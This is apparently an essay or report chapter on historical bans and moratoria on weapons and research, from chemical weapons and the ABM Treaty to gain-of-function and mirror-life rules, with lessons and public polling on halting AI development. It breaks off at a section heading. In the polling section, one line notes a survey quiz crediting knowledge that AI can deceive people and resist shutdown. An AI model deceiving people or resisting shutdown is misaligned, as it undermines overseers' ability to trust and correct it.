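The Chemical Weapons Convention's weak point is that governments can leave chemical weapons undeclared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors confirmed in 2014 that someone had used chlorine as a weapon there, and in 2017 that people had again died from sarin. Chlorine also purifies drinking water, so no treaty could remove it from a country.

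Members may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the first 25 years. The system is best at detecting large factories and tonnes of material. A few chemists developing a new agent in a small laboratory would be much harder to find, although the treaty bans their work as clearly as it bans a stockpile.

### What "develop" meant in the missile treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited a defensive technology. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other might strike first and use interceptors to shoot down the missiles fired in return. Each would then build more missiles to get through the other's defenses. The treaty eventually allowed each country a single site with 100 interceptor launchers.

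Article V went further and forbade both countries to "develop, test, or deploy" systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*. The treaty had no inspectors. Each government monitored the other through national technical means, chiefly satellites and radar, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

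Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began only when a prototype or experimental model left the laboratory for field testing. He gave the difficulty of verifying laboratory work, which satellites cannot observe, as an important reason for drawing the line there.

This definition still allowed designs and laboratory tests of almost anything. President Ronald Reagan's government could therefore pay for both after he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences partly based in space, in 1983. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported the plan, nevertheless complained that important projects needed a looser reading.

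In October 1985 the US national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television the government's view that the ABM Treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts", such as lasers (Harbour, *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*). The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* mentions testimony for another reading, under which development could continue until deployment. On that reading, the ban on development would have added almost nothing to the ban on deployment.

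The Reagan government kept to the narrower reading in practice for some years, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A ban that begins at field testing lets each side notice a breach, but the forbidden technology may be nearly finished by then. That was tolerable for missile defence, because a country would still have needed years to build and place enough interceptors to matter. The same kind of ban would be a poor choice for a technology that is dangerous as soon as a prototype works.

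### Blinding lasers, a ban on use before the weapon arrived

Governments can act early against a weapon without banning its development. In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna agreed on a protocol against laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, when hardly any army had them. Some delegates saw a chance to deal with the weapons before they were fully developed, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

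Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states from using these weapons or transferring them to anyone else. A state may still develop, make and keep them. The Red Cross had wanted a simpler rule against blinding as a method of warfare, but the delegates restricted the ban to weapons designed to blind. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these lasers can injure eyes by accident.

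The delegates did not need a new treaty because they could add a protocol to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. The convention consisted of general terms and separate protocols for particular weapons. Doswald-Beck explains in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that this structure let governments cover new weapons as they appeared.

A use ban may be enough for blinding lasers because few governments will pay to perfect a weapon that their soldiers may not fire. Poison gas is a counterexample, since states worked hard to develop it after promising not to use it, but they wanted it partly to deter gas attacks. Blinding lasers are less useful as a deterrent because an army attacked with them has many other ways to hit back. Governments also find it easier to give up a weapon that is not yet part of their war plans.

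### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In the autumn of 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its panel of scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. This gave the scientists a chance to argue against a weapon that nobody had built. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb. York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 and the Soviet blockade of Berlin as background to the decision.

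None of the eight members at the General Advisory Committee's meeting (1949) endorsed developing the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb, though their report recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield. Atomic bombs have a practical size limit, but once the Super worked, engineers could keep adding cheap fuel to make it larger, limited only by how they planned to deliver it. The committee expected it to have hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing bombs and to devastate hundreds of square miles.

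Six members, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that the United States should never produce the Super. They wrote that using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it "might become a weapon of genocide". They also argued that building one first would not stop the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if the Soviets used theirs, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. They thought the United States might set an example of limiting war by not building it.

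Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, favored conditional restraint. They called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested that the president invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because nobody could be sure that a design worked without a test explosion, which American instruments would very probably detect.

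This feature of the Super also undermined the usual case for studying a technology before deciding whether to build it. The committee believed theoretical work could never settle whether the bomb was possible, so research would lead directly to a test. The committee put the chance of success within five years at better than even.

The Commission's members were divided, and told President Harry Truman in a memorandum printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949) that they could not settle the question. Military leaders and powerful members of Congress wanted the bomb. At a meeting on 31 January 1950 that lasted only a few minutes, Truman asked whether the Russians could build it. His advisers said they could, and Truman decided he had no choice. He announced the same day that work would continue.

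The first American test, in November 1952, was nearly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a weapon with some hydrogen fuel in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His account is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example. It is weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which the United States never offered. Under that proposal, a Soviet test would have ended the pledge, and the United States would still have had its atomic bombs.

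### A crime for private persons

Governments that build nuclear weapons can still forbid everyone else from building them. The U.S. Code makes it a crime for any person, inside or outside the United States, to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, except in work that the government has authorised. The same section covers manufacture, possession and use. Congress passed the original provision in 1954 and amended it as late as 2004, according to Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010).

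Breaking this law, or attempting or conspiring to break it, carries a prison sentence of 25 years to life and a fine of up to $2 million. Some AI bills would also impose criminal penalties for development. Few people object to the nuclear law, probably because no private person has a legitimate use for a nuclear weapon. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, so the authorities can monitor the supply. Mill was willing to ban the manufacture of poisons bought only for murder, so he would hardly have objected to this law.

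### Which grounds hold, and how to write the rule

The case for a development ban is simplest when the technology has no good use. The advisory committee, for example, knew of no peaceful application for the Super. The case is nearly as clear for weapons that nobody can aim, such as plague, because they kill people far from the war. Mutual restraint can justify banning even a defensive technology, as in the ABM Treaty, but only while both sides think the agreement is worth keeping.

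A more general reason to ban development as well as use is that states may break their promises in wartime. Italy could break its promise not to use poison gas when it invaded Ethiopia because it already had the gas. But the same risk makes governments suspicious of development bans, since a state that gives up its weapons has nothing to retaliate with if another state cheats. Nixon could ignore this problem when he gave up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear ones.

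A purpose test seems unavoidable for materials that also have good uses, but its wording needs care. When Switzerland joined the Biological Weapons Convention, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment counted as designed for germ warfare. The United States objected that states should not decide this alone. It proposed covering only items whose design showed that they had no other use or were intended for germ warfare. Goldblat notes that very few items would meet that standard.

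A ban is even harder to word when it also covers research. In 1949 the American authorities in occupied Germany outlawed fundamental research "wholly or primarily of a military nature". Samuel Allison, who had directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, doubted that even a board of scientists could have helped a conscientious governor apply the rule. Leitenberg offers a more hopeful example from the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who said outsiders had correctly guessed the direction of Germany's secret wartime atomic research from its open scientific journals. However, they already suspected what the Germans might be trying to build.

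Where a ban begins therefore has to depend partly on what can be verified, and the same problem arises for proposed AI treaties. Starting a ban early leaves more time to prevent harm, but usually makes cheating harder to detect. Fermi and Rabi had found an unusually favourable case, because the builders could not finish the weapon without setting off an explosion that other countries could detect.

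## Case histories of research moratoria, and studies that compare them

Researchers and funding agencies have called most of the halts in civilian science, usually without inspectors and often without a law. Some gave people time to write rules and then ended. Others have lasted for decades, and one American suspension of virus research turned into a ban with no end date.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species into "recombinant" DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. Robert Pollack, a biologist, worried that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and that laboratories use constantly. Berg had not planned to put the genes into *E. coli*, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies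 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. But he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he paused the work.

By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues, working in other laboratories, had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Several scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to act, and its president turned to Berg for advice.

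In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in which they asked scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for care in experiments with other animal DNA.

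They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Cohen and Boyer, who were among the people best placed to continue the work, both signed.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says everyone complied and calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *DOOMSDAY* mentions a partial precedent from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. Those physicists kept doing the research.

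About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Most of the scientists agreed that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976. For each kind of experiment, they specified physical precautions, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and how weak the bacteria had to be. At the middle level of weakness, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines could be amended as researchers learned more. Within a few years, researchers found that the dangers were minimal.

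Congress never passed a law on the research, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called its own halt while a citizens' panel considered the matter. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, because it funded the vast majority of the projects.

The worldwide halt lasted about seven months and required little sacrifice. It covered a short list of experiments in a small number of laboratories, and there was almost nothing to sell yet. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first major company in the field, until 1976. The evidence about the risks also turned out to be reassuring. Nobody knows whether the same scientists would have given up the work permanently if they had found a serious danger, so the episode is a better precedent for pausing research than for abandoning it.

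### Viruses and federal money

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Its supporters hope to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, and its opponents fear that an altered strain will escape. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting about a year.

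The US government called the next halt. In 2014, staff at one federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox at another. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists to pause existing projects voluntarily. The NIH later let some of those projects continue. During the pause, a contractor assessed the risks and an advisory board proposed a review system. The health department adopted one in December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause after more than three years. Like the moratorium of 1974, it ended with new rules, although officials reviewed only a handful of projects under them.

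After the COVID-19 pandemic and a long dispute over whether the virus came from a laboratory, President Donald Trump signed a broader order in May 2025. Two days later the NIH stopped considering new grants for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and in June it said it would suspend existing ones, as Reason (2025) reported. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of the research, called the order a "major step". Other critics wanted an immediate ban on funding.

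The suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Scientists pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The order had given officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, but they took more than 14 months.

A policy that the United States Government (2026) issued in July 2026 bars federal funding for work that is likely to produce any of seven results and could seriously harm society. These results include making a pathogen easier to transmit, changing which species it infects, and bringing back an extinct pathogen. An independent board must review borderline projects. Scientists who fail to report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country or institution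 on a list of concern.

The U.S. policy on high-risk life sciences research prohibits only federal funding for it. The NIH director's description of the policy as "an explicit prohibition," in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), overstates its reach. A footnote in the policy states that stopping all such work would require a further statute. Universities that receive federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year. Laboratories that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may hurt their chances of federal funding later.

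Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe buildings and training instead.

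The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have written their guidance and set up the review system, so a harmless project can wait as long as a dangerous one. Berg and his colleagues instead made the end of their halt depend on evidence about the danger.

American cloud seeding shrank but did not end when the government cut its funding. The US military had seeded clouds to try to lengthen the monsoon over Vietnam, and after a public outcry the government gradually withdrew its support. Zahar Koretsky's research, described in Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology*, found that the government was spending barely a million dollars a year by 2000, but small projects to combat drought continued. Losing government money can end a field that needs large laboratories, but it may only shrink one that a county or a start-up can afford.

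### Human embryos

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a ban on growing human embryos in a laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that point the first trace of the body's axis appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it in laws or guidelines. The 14-day rule has no end date, but it allows licensed research on younger embryos.

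For decades the rule against growing human embryos past 14 days prevented almost no experiments, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for much longer than a week. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the rule. Pressure to change it grew once it began to prevent experiments. In 2021 the main international society for stem-cell research dropped its blanket prohibition on growing embryos past 14 days, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed a limit of 28 days. The rule's first quarter-century is therefore weaker evidence than the years since 2016 about whether scientists will obey a limit that prevents experiments they want to do.

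Germline editing makes changes to an embryo's genes that the resulting child can pass on. Participants at an international summit in December 2015 called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and there was broad agreement in society. They supported continued laboratory research.

That month Congress forbade the US Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for trials of the technique, and it has renewed the provision since. Like the 1996 bar on funding embryo research, the provision is a clause in a spending law, but it effectively prohibits trials by privately funded laboratories too, because they can't legally run one without the agency's permission.

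In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was later born from an edited embryo. Chinese guidelines already opposed such work but carried no criminal penalty. In 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. By a 2020 count, 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on the subject prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

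Berg was one of 18 scientists and ethicists who called in 2019 for a worldwide moratorium on clinical use, perhaps for five years. Each country could then decide for itself after public notice and debate. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg, thought a moratorium would be too rigid. In 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Late that year the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

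The rules did not prevent the first births, which many researchers learned of only afterwards. But no one is publicly known to have repeated the experiment since, although the basic methods have been published. A doctor who tried would need a clinic, willing parents and a months-long pregnancy, and would risk prison in many countries.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with fine particles sprayed into the stratosphere. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention agreed that no large-scale geoengineering should take place without adequate scientific grounds and controls, but they made an exception for small studies. The agreement is not binding, and the United States is not a party. Most of the restraint has come from scientists and campaigners.

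Scientists largely avoided publishing on geoengineering until 2006, according to AI Impacts' case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, wrote about it, and the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009.

Outdoor tests fared worse. In 2011 a British project called SPICE planned to spray water from a kilometre-long hose hung from a balloon. Its funder postponed the test to allow more discussion with the public, and the team cancelled it in 2012, after a dispute over a patent application. Harvard University's SCoPEx project planned to release a small amount of particles and measure how they behaved. Its first flight, planned for 2021 over northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected. Harvard's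 advisory committee recommended a delay, and the university ended the project in 2024.

The objection was mainly to what might follow, since hardly anyone thought a hose of water was dangerous. Opponents quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) feared that outdoor tests would lead to billionaires or single countries using the technology without wider agreement, and that it would distract people from cutting emissions. Kaufman's *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (2025) describes a 2025 study in which more than 40 experts warned that the particles could also heat the stratosphere and alter winds, making winters warmer in northern Eurasia.

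The opposition has been less effective against private companies. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico, each carrying less than 10 grams of sulphur, and sold credits for the supposed cooling. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023. Tennessee prohibited geoengineering in 2024, and Florida made it a felony in 2025. That year another company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop particles and a way of spreading them. A British government agency also offered to fund small outdoor experiments that year.

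Campaigners could stop SCoPEx because Harvard had an advisory committee that listened to them, whereas a start-up answers mainly to its investors. The campaign may therefore have stopped the developer most willing to publish its results and accept a decision against it.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. The amino acids in natural proteins are almost all left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would have all of these reversed.

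In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against building a mirror bacterium, a cell made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought nobody would be able to build one for at least ten years. They asked funders not to support the work unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe, but they wanted research to continue on individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful drugs.

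Scientists discussed the warning at a conference in Paris in June 2025. The American policy of July 2026 applied the warning to federally funded research, with a footnote that includes the creation of mirror organisms among the banned kinds of research. Two months later, 虎嗅网 reported that no government had passed a law against creating them, and that some scientists opposed a ban at that stage.

Collingridge's readers might consider the timing close to ideal, because scientists can already describe the danger and no company or profession yet depends on the technology. Researchers also lose little by giving up mirror bacteria if they can keep the mirror molecules. But like the 14-day rule before 2016, this halt forbids something that nobody can yet do. It will face a harder test if someone assembles most of the parts while doing permitted research.

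### Counting cases of restraint

Five histories cannot show how often people turn down a technology. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has tried to collect as many examples as possible. In a forum comment, Maas said the list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much further analysis.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas writes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never went beyond the planning stage. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

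Other cases are less convincing as examples of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the batteries of the time were heavy and gave a short range, which may have mattered more. The Soviet Union dropped an early computer network after a committee withdrew support. Cost and rivalry between officials often explain such decisions better than caution does.

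Restraint means that someone wanted the technology, thought it would work, and still decided against it. The best evidence of restraint is a record, made at the time, of the decision-makers' reasons. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA is such a record, since its signatories called some of the postponed experiments scientifically worthwhile. A cancelled military project may have left no files, or its files may show that the engineers expected it to fail.

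Maas argues that once a state has rejected a weapon, later observers often wrongly assume that it could never have worked. People also remember failures of arms control better than weapons that nobody built, and a technology rejected early may leave no trace. All of this would make restraint look rarer than it is.

The way researchers find their cases makes successful restraint look more common than it is. AI Impacts' *resisted technological temptations project* describes brainstorming and asking others for examples, then choosing a promising one. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds without a matching list of failures, which nobody has made. Even if all 160 of Maas's cases are genuine, the success rate would be 80 percent if people had seriously tried to stop 200 technologies, but 1 percent if they had tried to stop 16,000.

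### Three valuable technologies that people held back

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, examined fewer cases but tried to estimate the monetary value of what was given up in each. It looked for technologies that someone could have gained a lot from but gave up because of concerns about harm to others. The table uses figures from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

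| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners opposed outdoor tests |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, accidents and political decisions |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards |

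In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. The figures in that row are very uncertain. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) says only that such trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month, saving "many thousands of lives". The geoengineering figure depends on the method working, which opponents dispute and nobody has been able to test.

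More evidence supports the nuclear figures. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger cites a study of what happened when Germany closed half its reactors. Operating costs rose by $1.6 billion a year and climate damage by $1.8 billion, and air pollution caused 1,100 more deaths a year. Germany gained about $0.2 billion a year from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents. In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because safety rules became stricter and changed often.

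Rules on the use of nuclear power also slowed its development. Manufacturers normally learn to make a product more cheaply by making more of it, and engineers had fewer chances to learn when regulators and protesters reduced the number of new plants. But France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors, so the countries that refused to build them gave up the benefits without removing the technology from the world.

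Korzekwa thinks social norms are a strong reason why people leave valuable technologies alone. A drug company that infected volunteers against the regulator's rules would risk its reputation as well as a fine. Scientists have particular influence early on, when politicians and the public look to them for what is acceptable. Their communities are small enough for one respected person to change the norm, as Crutzen did. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for blocking something good.

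The studies are weakest on whether any one actor was strongly tempted to pursue these technologies. Cooling the planet might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but AI Impacts estimates the net gain for one large country at about $10 billion a year, 100 to 1,000 times less. A vaccine maker would not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. People may have given up these technologies fairly easily because nobody stood to collect most of the value. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

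### How much difference did protest make?

One researcher, who had also taken part in protests about AI, estimated how much protests raised the probability of the outcome in several disputes over technology. The estimates are 30 to 60 percentage points for the end of the Harvard experiment, 30 to 50 for Europe's halt in the late 1990s on approving new genetically modified crops, 10 to 30 for Germany's exit from nuclear power, and 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision in the 1960s not to build nuclear weapons.

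These numbers are informed guesses. The researcher spent only two to four hours on each case and chose disputes in which protest might have mattered. An early version of the calculation treated the outcome as certain once people had protested, and the researcher changed it after a reader pointed out that this exaggerated the protesters' influence. The ranking is still plausible, because a few groups can stop one experiment more easily than they can change a government's defence policy. AI Impacts also found that small groups had blocked individual projects.

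### Is technology unstoppable?

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses often treated its development as inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist at the chip company Nvidia, told senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." He pointed out that anyone can read the published algorithms and send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

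Dally was right that nobody can withdraw a published algorithm, but people can know how to do something and still not do it. Biologists had already published the basic methods of recombinant DNA when they agreed to put off the riskiest experiments, and would-be embryo editors can look up the techniques today. Blumenthal's remark was a prediction about politics, and he was one of the people who could have changed the result. If enough legislators expect a pause to fail, they won't propose one, and the prediction will come true even if a pause was possible.

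Opponents of the inevitability claim exaggerate too. *Can a technology really be stopped?* is a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting work on superintelligence. The page lists American rules on drugs, housing, childcare and hairdressing. These rules raise costs and delay products, but they have not stopped Americans from building houses or cutting hair. Its uranium example is better, because private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the energy would be.

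In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger distinguishes inventing a technology from copying it. Invention usually depends on a few cities with skilled people, money and settled laws, so strict rules in those places can slow a whole field. Copying is much easier, because the designs exist and everyone can see the benefits. Heninger's evidence is that countries building nuclear plants still use types of reactor developed before 1970. That may also be because builders prefer designs they know, but if Heninger is right, restricting development is more likely to work than trying to stop a finished technology from spreading.

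A more cautious version of the inevitability claim is that people will eventually build every important technology. The case histories can't rule this out, since most of the worldwide pauses Heninger found have lasted about 50 years. But a delay that long could still matter a great deal if people used it to make the technology safer.

### How AI differs

Nobody was selling recombinant DNA in 1974 or mirror bacteria in 2024, but AI already had large investors when Korzekwa wrote in 2023, shortly after Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Senate that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Heninger's general reply to such promises is that policymakers can't tell them from the hype around other technologies. That reply is weaker now that more than a billion people use chatbots. Maas observes that restraint was easier when a technology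 took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they work on the next.

When a government tries to limit research, who funds the work matters as much as how much funding it gets. The NIH could enforce the 1976 guidelines because it paid for most of the research, and the gain-of-function policy also relies on control of funding. Leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so withholding government grants would hardly affect them. To restrict them, a government would need a law, or control over something else they depend on.

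Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, which may make a moratorium easier. Heninger notes that several stages of the supply chain also depend on one or a few firms. A rule on virus research has to reach more parties. But the AI companies compete with one another, and some are in rival countries, whereas the biologists of 1974 mostly belonged to one profession and could meet in one conference centre.

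AI compares worst with other technologies in how easily it can be copied. A trained model is software, so people can send it abroad, which they can't do with a power station, and its developers can work from almost anywhere. Korzekwa points out that inspectors would also have trouble telling a data centre that is training a model from one that is updating a search engine. A halt before training avoids part of this problem, because there is no finished model to copy and the largest training runs need enormous numbers of chips. This advantage would shrink if researchers learned to train equally capable models with far fewer chips.

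Korzekwa's last reason for pessimism is that a few failures were tolerable in most of the earlier cases. Someone who worries about nuclear waste would think two power plants roughly twice as bad as one, so a rule that prevents most of the plants prevents most of the harm. The rule against germline editing survived He Jiankui's breach, which affected three children and led governments to tighten their laws. If one very powerful AI system could endanger everyone, a halt that worked as well as the one on germline editing would not be good enough.

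## What surveys and citizens' panels show about decisions to build

A halt on AI development would probably need a law, and legislators are more likely to pass one if voters want it. In polls in 2025 and 2026, large majorities of Americans said they were worried about AI. But many pollsters asked about regulation in general or about the use of AI, and someone can want strict rules on AI in schools and hiring without wanting anyone to stop training models.

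### Questions about use, speed and building

In March 2026, 74 percent of American adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an August 2026 survey in which 59 percent wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Rules on how AI is used could satisfy most of these people.

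Survey questions about speed come closer to asking about development. In September 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Legislators can't learn from these answers what people want done about the pace.

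People can also want a technology's development to slow down and still feel they have to adopt it. In March 2026 the polling company Ipsos found that 66 percent of Americans thought AI development needed to slow down and 76 percent thought people needed to keep up with it, according to a memo by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026). The 100 workers with the new tool could give both answers without contradicting themselves. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users said they were worried about AI, so daily use does not show that people are content with it either.

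People express a different concern when a question mentions other countries. In June 2026, 43 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important. Some people who want AI development to slow down probably also want their country to stay ahead.

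### The October 2025 poll on superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, paid for one of the first large polls on whether anyone should build it. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read that "superhuman AI" means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also rated possible benefits, such as ending disease, and risks, such as human extinction.

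The Future of Life Institute found that 64 percent of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Thirty percent wanted it never developed, and 34 percent wanted it only after confirmation that it could be controlled, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. A majority therefore supported at least a moratorium, but only a minority supported a permanent ban. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that for "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals, 17 percent said never and 40 percent wanted to wait for proof of safety.

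Only 5 percent of respondents wanted superhuman AI developed as quickly as possible. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, presented this result in an institute statement as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." But about 11 percent of respondents were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes, and others were undecided or had mixed views.

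When the pollsters asked about several policies separately, respondents liked most of them. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Regulating AI "like software" was more popular than the pause, although most software is sold without official approval. Among people who knew least about AI, 39 percent supported unrestricted development, but an immediate pause was their second most popular policy. Some people probably agree with any policy that sounds reasonable, so the question that made them choose one position is better evidence than the separate questions.

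The institute also reports that better-informed people were more cautious. Of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 percent opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49 percent of those who scored lowest. But the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so a high score may partly reflect how much bad news about AI someone has heard. People who called themselves experts or worked in AI were more open to unrestricted development.

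### The same ban with two different alternatives

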